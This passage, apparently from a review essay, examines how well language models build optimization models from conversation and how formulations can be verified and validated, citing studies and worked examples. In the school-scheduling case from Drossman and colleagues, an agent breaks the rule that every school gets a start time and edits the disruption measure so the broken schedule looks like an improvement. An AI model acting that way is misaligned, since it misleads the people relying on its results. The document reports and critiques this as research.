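All these methods spread the requirements over a conversation, and there is strong evidence that language models handle this badly. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving math problems, and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 language models, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once.

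The models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received the same pieces as a list in one message, so the splitting itself didn't cause the drop. The conversations reduced the models' best-case performance by 16%, but the larger effect was on consistency. The gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled. The models tended to propose full answers too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then build on those first attempts even after the user supplied the missing facts. In a smaller test with two models, the effect appeared with only two turns.

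Newer models have improved somewhat. *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, in The Decoder, reports that Laban's team found the average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, with some models losing only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with five models, scored from 0 to 1. Scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for the older GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so a ranking based on single messages can't be assumed to hold in conversations.

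Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the problem. They replaced all of them except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on average, and the effect varied widely. On pass-or-fail tasks, this fixed about half of the failed conversations but made 15% of the successful ones fail. Deleting a model's earlier replies is therefore not a safe general remedy, especially in a modeling conversation, where some of them would contain the agreed definitions.

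*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) offers a different explanation. The simulated users in Laban and colleagues' test never correct the model's wrong assumptions, so the model gets no indication that they are wrong. Rewriting the users' messages to make their intent clearer recovered much of the lost performance. This matters for optimization because a principal who sees Everett starting at 7:50 can object. Laban, however, suspects that real losses are larger than the measured ones, because real users change their minds.

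None of the six tasks in these experiments involved building an optimization model. The comparison also favors single messages because the single message was complete. A user who could write a complete description wouldn't need an interview. Other users would send an incomplete message, and a model that performs a third worse in a conversation that supplies all the facts may still do better than one working from that message.

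When Laban and colleagues repeated all the requirements in a final message, GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It scored 90.9 when it received the same requirements in a single message with no conversation before it. So it seems better to hold the conversation first, write up what the user has confirmed, and then build the model from that document in a fresh session. Laban's team gives similar advice to users whose conversations go wrong. *ORPilot*'s interview already ends in a structured summary.

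The 90.9 is probably too high for this purpose, because the researchers' list of requirements was complete and correct. A summary written by a language model can drop or distort a requirement, just as the questioning agent of She and colleagues damaged correct facts while inserting new ones. The user has to read the summary before the modeling starts and again after each revision.

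## Checking whether a formulation captures intent

However carefully a system questions the user, someone still has to decide whether to trust the formulation it produces. Two checks can inform that decision: verification tests whether a model matches its specification, for instance whether the code contains every rule in the description, and validation tests whether it is the right model for the purpose. *Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025), a review of the field, describes validation as ensuring that the model, code and solutions fit the requirements and meet the users' needs. The review says this often takes repeated review by domain experts, and it counts nine studies that focused on validation.

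Software engineers face the same gap between specification and intent. According to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), program verification mostly establishes that code meets its specification and offers little help in judging whether the specification captures the program's purpose. *Intent Formalization* (2026) proposes evaluating specifications on whether they capture that purpose.

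Six kinds of evidence are available for an optimization model:

| Evidence | What it compares the formulation with | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Solver status | Nothing outside the formulation | Any wrong model that has a solution |
| Optimal value | A reference value for one set of data | A wrong rule that leaves the value unchanged |
| Equivalence check | A reference formulation | A mistake in the reference |
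| Consistency check | The description | A mistake or gap in the description |
| The person's judgment | What the person wants | Anything the displayed plan doesn't show |
| Results in use | What happens after the decision | A better plan that nobody tried |

Only the decision-maker's judgment and the results of using the model can validate it directly. The other checks either compare it with documents or don't compare it with anything.

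### Solver status and optimal values

A solver can solve a wrong model to optimality, so Astorga and colleagues call solver status an imperfect signal of correctness. *VeriSimpl* (2026) lists errors that don't stop code from running, such as a slightly misstated constraint or an objective that adds things up wrongly. For one type of problem, *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) cites a gap of up to 90 percentage points between the share of generated models that a solver finds feasible and the share that are correct.

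A matching optimal value is better evidence, but it covers only one set of data. Suppose a company can open depots at three sites and must open exactly two. The system writes "at most two" instead, an error that Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, use as an example. The best total gain under each rule is:

| Gains from the three depots | Exactly two | At most two |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4 and 3 | 9 | 9 |
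| 5, −1 and −2 | 4 | 5 |

The correct rule allows three choices, one for each pair of depots, while the wrong rule allows seven because it also lets the company open one depot or none. As long as every depot makes money, the solver opens two under either rule, so tests with positive gains would give equal values no matter how many were run. The values differ only when a second depot would lose money.

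In general, if $A$ and $B$ are the feasible regions of two models with the same objective $f$,

$$\max_{x \in A} f(x) = \max_{x \in B} f(x) \quad \text{does not imply} \quad A = B$$

*SemOPT* (2026) reports a case from its own tests in which the description called for a total investment of 200,000 yuan, but the system wrote "at most 200,000". The best plan happened to use the whole budget, so the optimal values matched despite the different constraint.

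*SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026) gives the example of a workshop with 100 machine hours. A desk earns $50, a bookshelf earns $30, each takes an hour, and the workshop can sell at most 70 bookshelves. A model that omits the sales limit still gives the right answer, 100 desks for $5,000. But if the profit on a bookshelf rises to $60, the faulty model recommends 100 bookshelves, 30 more than the workshop can sell. The right plan is then 70 bookshelves and 30 desks.

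The test can also reject a correct model. A formulation that measures cost in cents gives the same plan as one in dollars, but its optimal value is a hundred times larger.

An optimization expert reviewed 18 of Astorga and colleagues' generated models by hand. Two models had the right objective value but were wrong, and two that the expert considered correct had slightly wrong values. The paper reports 82% agreement between the value check and the expert, though four disagreements out of 18 would make it 78%. Constraints were the most common source of error and were wrong in more than half of the incorrect models.

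Li and colleagues had experts label 6,292 formulations from thirteen language models. For some of these models, up to 31.1% of the formulations with the right value still contained an error. The most common errors were in the decision variables, such as allowing a fractional number of trucks. That error doesn't change the value when the best plan uses whole trucks anyway.

By contrast, Zhu and Xu (2026), in *ModelEquivBench*, found no case in which a strict value comparison accepted a formulation that their method proved wrong. But their method succeeded in only 246 of 1,038 attempts to determine whether the feasible regions were equal, so it could have missed such cases. Value matching seems good enough for a rough comparison of language models, since most of its verdicts are right, but it isn't enough to establish that a particular company's model is safe to use, especially if the company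 will run it again with new data.

### Comparing two formulations

An equivalence checker compares the formulations themselves, so it can find differences that don't affect today's optimum. It first has to match up the variables, because one model may call the number of desks $x$ and another $d_1$. In SOVER, a language model proposes the matches. A logic solver then searches for counterexamples to two conditions. Write $C_A(x)$ for "plan $x$ satisfies the constraints of model A" and $O_A(x)$ for the plan's cost in that model:

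$$C_A(x) \iff C_B(x) \quad \text{for every plan } x$$

$$O_A(x) \le O_A(y) \iff O_B(x) \le O_B(y) \quad \text{for all feasible } x, y$$

In words, the conditions are that the two models allow the same plans and rank them in the same order. If both hold, the same plans have the lowest cost in each model. Changing dollars to cents passes because it preserves the ranking. The workshop's faulty model fails because it allows 100 bookshelves, and the solver can return that plan as a counterexample.

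Bhattacharyya and Baranwal tested SOVER on pairs made by altering existing formulations. It correctly classified 2,173 of 2,178 linear pairs (including models with whole-number variables) and 149 of 150 nonlinear pairs, for which it allows a small numerical tolerance. In 243 of the linear pairs, one model lacked constraints that didn't affect the optimum, like the limit on bookshelves. SOVER classified 241 of these correctly, and an earlier checker, EquivaMap, classified 197 correctly. The logic solver took an average of 0.03 seconds per linear pair, and matching variables took most of the remaining seven seconds. Most of the pairs were deliberate variations on a single model, so matching their variables was probably easier than it would be for two models that different people wrote from scratch.

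ModelEquivBench separates the comparison into seven results, covering whether the code yields a readable model, whether the variables match, and whether the feasible regions, ranking of plans, optimal values and best plans agree. Feasible regions account for two of the seven because a model with extra variables needs a different test. Each verdict comes with evidence that a separate program can check. For example, adding the inequalities $x \le 60$ and $y \le 40$ proves that every plan satisfying both also satisfies $x + y \le 100$, so the evidence is the pair of multipliers, 1 and 1. A single plan that belongs to only one of two regions proves that they differ. When the method finds no proof either way, it returns "unknown".

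Zhu and Xu gave each of three language models 173 problems in two wordings, with one attempt at each and no repairs.

| Outcome, out of 346 attempts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code gave a readable model | 334 | 156 | 196 |
| Variables matched with the reference | 277 | 130 | 164 |
| Proved to have the same feasible region | 108 | 41 | 84 |
| Proved to have a different feasible region | 6 | 4 | 3 |
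| Readable, but proved to differ in some respect | 49 | 35 | 25 |

Most of the proven differences involved the optimal value (42, 31 and 22 cases), so an exact value comparison would have flagged those too. The low number of readable models from Claude Sonnet 4.6 reflects a strict output format as well as modeling skill. Many cases remain unknown because a verdict requires proof.

Both methods need a trusted reference formulation. A company has one if it is translating an old model into new software or checking that an edit left the rest of the model alone, but a school district building its first start-time model does not. If the reference contains an error, as many benchmark answers do, the checker will accept any formulation that repeats it.

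### Checking the formulation against the text

Without a reference, a system can compare the formulation with the description. OptArgus checks whether the mathematics fits the text, then whether the code fits the mathematics. Both checks matter because the mathematics and code can agree while both omit a requirement, as *ORSMT* (2026) points out. OptArgus assigns the objective, variables, constraints and code to four specialist language-model agents and merges their findings into a short report.

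On 484 formulations that experts had certified correct, OptArgus raised no alarm in 85.3% of cases, compared with 48.3% for a single agent doing the whole job. When the researchers planted one error in each of 1,266 formulations, OptArgus's top finding was in the right broad category 76.7% of the time but identified the exact type of error only 40.3% of the time. On the 6,292 real outputs, OptArgus scored 0.617 out of 1 and the single agent scored 0.521 on a measure that combines the share of errors a checker finds with the share of its alarms that are right. A clean report from OptArgus is therefore some evidence, but far from proof, that a formulation fits the text.

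*Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) uses back-translation, a technique for checking translations between human languages. One agent summarizes the description as a standard type of problem with its usual rules. For instance, a problem about moving water between reservoirs is a maximum-flow problem, in which the water entering each intermediate reservoir must equal the water leaving it. After the system writes a formulation, another agent turns the formulation back into a summary, and a third compares the two summaries. The system also puts the solver's solution into plain language, and an agent checks it for absurdities.

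This raised the average accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak language model, from 32.7% to 64.3% on five benchmarks. On IndustryOR, accuracy was 45% with the full method, 41% without the check on solutions and 29% without the comparison of summaries.

Liu and colleagues also report that the checks had a precision of 83% to 93% on correct and deliberately damaged models, but nine in ten were damaged. If precision here means the share of rejected models that were faulty, a checker that rejected everything would score 90%. The gains in accuracy are better evidence that the method works.

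*An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models*, a 2025 paper by Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi of IBM Research, takes another approach, borrowed from software testing. Language-model agents write tests from the problem description without seeing the model under test. To measure how good the tests are, another agent plants a small error in a trial model, such as changing $x + y \le 8$ to $x + y \le 7$. Across 97 problems, the tests caught 69% to 76% of these errors, depending on which language models the agents used.

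The researchers then ran the tests on nine models from a different version of their system. The tests rejected both wrong models, but also two of the seven correct ones. Nine cases are too few to give a reliable error rate. Zadorojniy and colleagues had started with a random sample of 100 problems and removed three because their descriptions were ambiguous, which left the 97. That was reasonable, because anyone writing a test from an ambiguous sentence has to assume one of its readings.

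Tests can also change the data and check whether the answer moves as it should. For example, more machine hours should never lower the workshop's best profit. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* criticizes a cruder test, which pushes a number to an extreme and flags a constraint as possibly missing if the optimal value changes by less than 5%. This test can flag a constraint that is in the model. If the workshop's sales limit for bookshelves drops from 70 to zero, the correct model still recommends 100 desks, because the limit matters only once bookshelves earn more than desks.

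Language models can also score a formulation against the text. Astorga and colleagues' system scores each candidate by comparing it with a fixed baseline. On IndustryOR problems for which the system had found a correct answer, these scores had a correlation of 0.48 with correctness, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship. Asking for a score from 1 to 100 without a comparison gave a correlation of 0.23, which was not statistically significant. A correlation of 0.48 is useful for deciding which candidate to develop further, but many wrong formulations will still score well.

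### A faithful copy of a wrong description

Even if all of these checks worked perfectly, they would show only that the formulation fits the description. If the description is wrong, the formulation will be wrong in the same way and still pass.

For example, the depot manager writes "open two of the three depots" but means that the budget covers up to two. An accurate system produces the rule "exactly two". OptArgus finds no mismatch with the text, and Opt-Verifier's back-translation agrees with the original summary. Tests based on the text also pass, as does a comparison with a reference that an expert wrote from the same sentence. If the three depots have gains of 5, −1 and −2, the rule forces the company to open one that loses money.

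If the system had written "at most two", as the manager intended, a good text checker would have flagged it as an error. So when the description is wrong, a more accurate checker can push the system away from the intended model. Similarly, for the production planner who forgot to mention overtime, a checker would enforce the stated capacity even though it leaves overtime out.

Checks that use general knowledge may catch a bad description. If the text implied that more water leaves a reservoir than enters it, Opt-Verifier's search for absurd solutions might expose the problem. But opening a depot at a loss isn't absurd, since companies sometimes do it to reach more customers. Only somebody who knows this company's reasons can tell whether the plan is a mistake.

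### The person as the last check

That leaves the decision-maker, who may not understand the mathematics. Drossman and colleagues describe a conversation in which this caused trouble. Everett's simulated principal asked an agent that could rewrite the model's code whether the students could be spread out more evenly. The agent moved Everett to 9:30 and then offered to let some schools go without a start time, "to illustrate just how tight things are." The principal agreed, and the agent changed the code so that McCoppin, a pre-kindergarten with 225 students in the data, could have one start time or none.

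Leaving McCoppin without a start time breaks the only rule that every schedule must satisfy. The lowest possible peak is 1,987 students when all ten schools are scheduled, but it falls to 1,909 without McCoppin because that school's students no longer count toward any time slot. The agent also changed the disruption measure to leave McCoppin out of the average whenever it had no start time. Someone who looked only at the peak and the disruption measure could mistake the faulty schedule for an improvement.

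The agent's code also numbered the schools inconsistently. It counted from one for McCoppin, which was correct, but from zero for Everett, so a change meant for Everett would have applied to a different school.

Drossman and colleagues conclude that the principal had no way to detect the broken rule. That seems too strong for this conversation, because the agent had openly proposed breaking it. The principal was also a language model, and its utility table didn't include the requirement that every school have a start time. A real principal might well have asked what McCoppin's families were supposed to do, especially if the timetable had a blank next to the school's name. But many modeling errors are never announced and leave no blank. For example, you couldn't tell from a plan to make 100 desks that the model was missing a limit on bookshelves.

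### Tools, restatements and test scenarios

Preventing a system from making certain errors can protect people who wouldn't notice them. The school study did this with four fixed tools, none of which could remove the rule about start times. The agent that used these tools succeeded more often than the agents that wrote code, but this may be partly because the tools were easier to use.

However, the tools cover only the requests their designers anticipated. Suppose a parent wants Muir and Ortega to start at the same time, no matter which time, because many families have children at both. None of the four tools can express this. The agent could fix both schools at each of the three times in turn, but it would have no such workaround for a more complicated request. The tools also guarantee only that the model is valid. An agent can use them correctly and still build the wrong model, for example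 by capping the average change at 12 minutes when the parent would have accepted 20.

A plain-language restatement lets the user check the model without reading the mathematics. *OptiChat* (2025) presents a system that describes existing optimization models to practitioners and answers questions about them. The researchers tried it on 24 models from areas such as supply chains and oil refining, and compared its output with descriptions and answers written by 29 people with optimization experience. Automatic descriptions would save experts time, but they help with validation only if a reader can spot a wrong rule in them.

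Whether a restatement helps the user catch a misreading depends on its wording. If the bakery owner writes "Demand for A is 60" and the system replies that the plan respects a demand of 60 for A, the owner will agree under either reading. A more useful reply would state a consequence, such as "You may make fewer than 60 of A without paying a penalty." An owner with a contract to supply 60 would object to that. The restatement should also be based on the final code, since a summary of the original conversation could miss an error introduced later. The language model that writes the restatement can still make mistakes.

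Test scenarios go further by asking the user to judge a specific case. The system could ask the depot manager, "If two of the sites would lose money, should we open just one?" The answer shows whether the manager meant "exactly two" or "at most two", which today's data can't show. For the workshop, the system could ask about a month in which bookshelves earn more than desks. Once the user has approved some scenarios, the system can rerun them after each change to the model, as programmers do with software tests.

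Scenarios that reveal a difference are hard to find, but equivalence checkers could help. If a system writes one formulation for each plausible reading, a checker like SOVER can look for a plan that one formulation allows and another forbids, and the system can show that plan to the user. This wouldn't require a trusted reference, because the user would judge the plan. But it wouldn't catch a requirement missing from all the formulations, such as the logistics manager's wish to keep drivers on their usual routes.

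Restricted tools have to be designed and checked, so they suit problems that many people will bring to the same system. Restatements take little enough effort to use every time. Scenarios take more of the user's attention, so it makes sense to save them for rules that the current plan doesn't test and that could do serious harm if wrong.

### Results in use

The most direct test of a model is to use its plans. If the bakery makes no A and a customer sends a bill for missed deliveries, the owner learns that the 60 was a contractual commitment. Boston's school schedule failed a similar test before it took effect, when families objected to it. None of the checkers above has this kind of evidence, because their developers tested them on benchmark problems with no real decision-maker.

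Results arrive late, though, and show only what happened under the chosen plan. If a bakery plans for a contract it doesn't have, its accounts won't show that another plan would have earned more. A bad result can also come from bad luck or bad data rather than a wrong formulation.

A company can reduce the risk by running the model alongside its usual planning for a while and having its planners explain where they disagree with it. This works for weekly deliveries, but a school district can't try out a new timetable alongside its current one.

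### Is every clarification just more text?

A skeptic could argue that these checks have the same problem as the original description. If a description doesn't determine what the person wants, neither does an answer to a question, a comment on a schedule or an approved restatement. Each is more text to interpret, and checking that interpretation takes still more text.

This is correct as an argument against proof. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) likewise concedes that nobody can formally guarantee a program does what the user intended while the intention exists only in the user's mind and in imperfect language. Its method checks a program against a formal specification and relies on that specification being a good account of what the user wants.

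But a decision-maker needs enough confidence to act, which is less than proof. Suppose the two readings of the bakery owner's sentence are equally likely, and the owner's reaction to a test plan points to the right one 90% of the time. After one reaction, the probability of the reading it favors is 90%. After two independent reactions that agree, it is

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.988$$

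Each reaction is also text and can mislead, but together they leave much less doubt than the original sentence did. One limit of the calculation is that two reactions are rarely independent, because an owner who misunderstands the question will probably misunderstand it again. The calculation also compares only the readings that somebody has listed, so if the correct reading is not among them, it will give a high probability to a wrong one.

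Asking for reactions to concrete plans also avoids some of the ambiguity of verbal descriptions. A parent and a system may interpret "not too early" differently, but a 7:50 start for Everett is unambiguous. If the parent rejects that schedule, their rejection is evidence about what they want, even if "early" is never defined. It may still be unclear whether the parent dislikes the start time itself or the effect on a sibling's school. Showing another schedule that changes only one of these can help.

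Approval of a plan is less informative than rejection. If the depot manager likes a plan to open the two best sites for a gain of 9, both rules recommend that plan, so the approval doesn't show which rule the manager wants. Approval has the same weakness as a matching optimal value, because it covers one plan under one set of data. It doesn't test plans the manager never saw, rules that don't matter this year, or effects on people who weren't asked. And if the manager had no settled view beforehand, the approval may depend partly on which plan came first.
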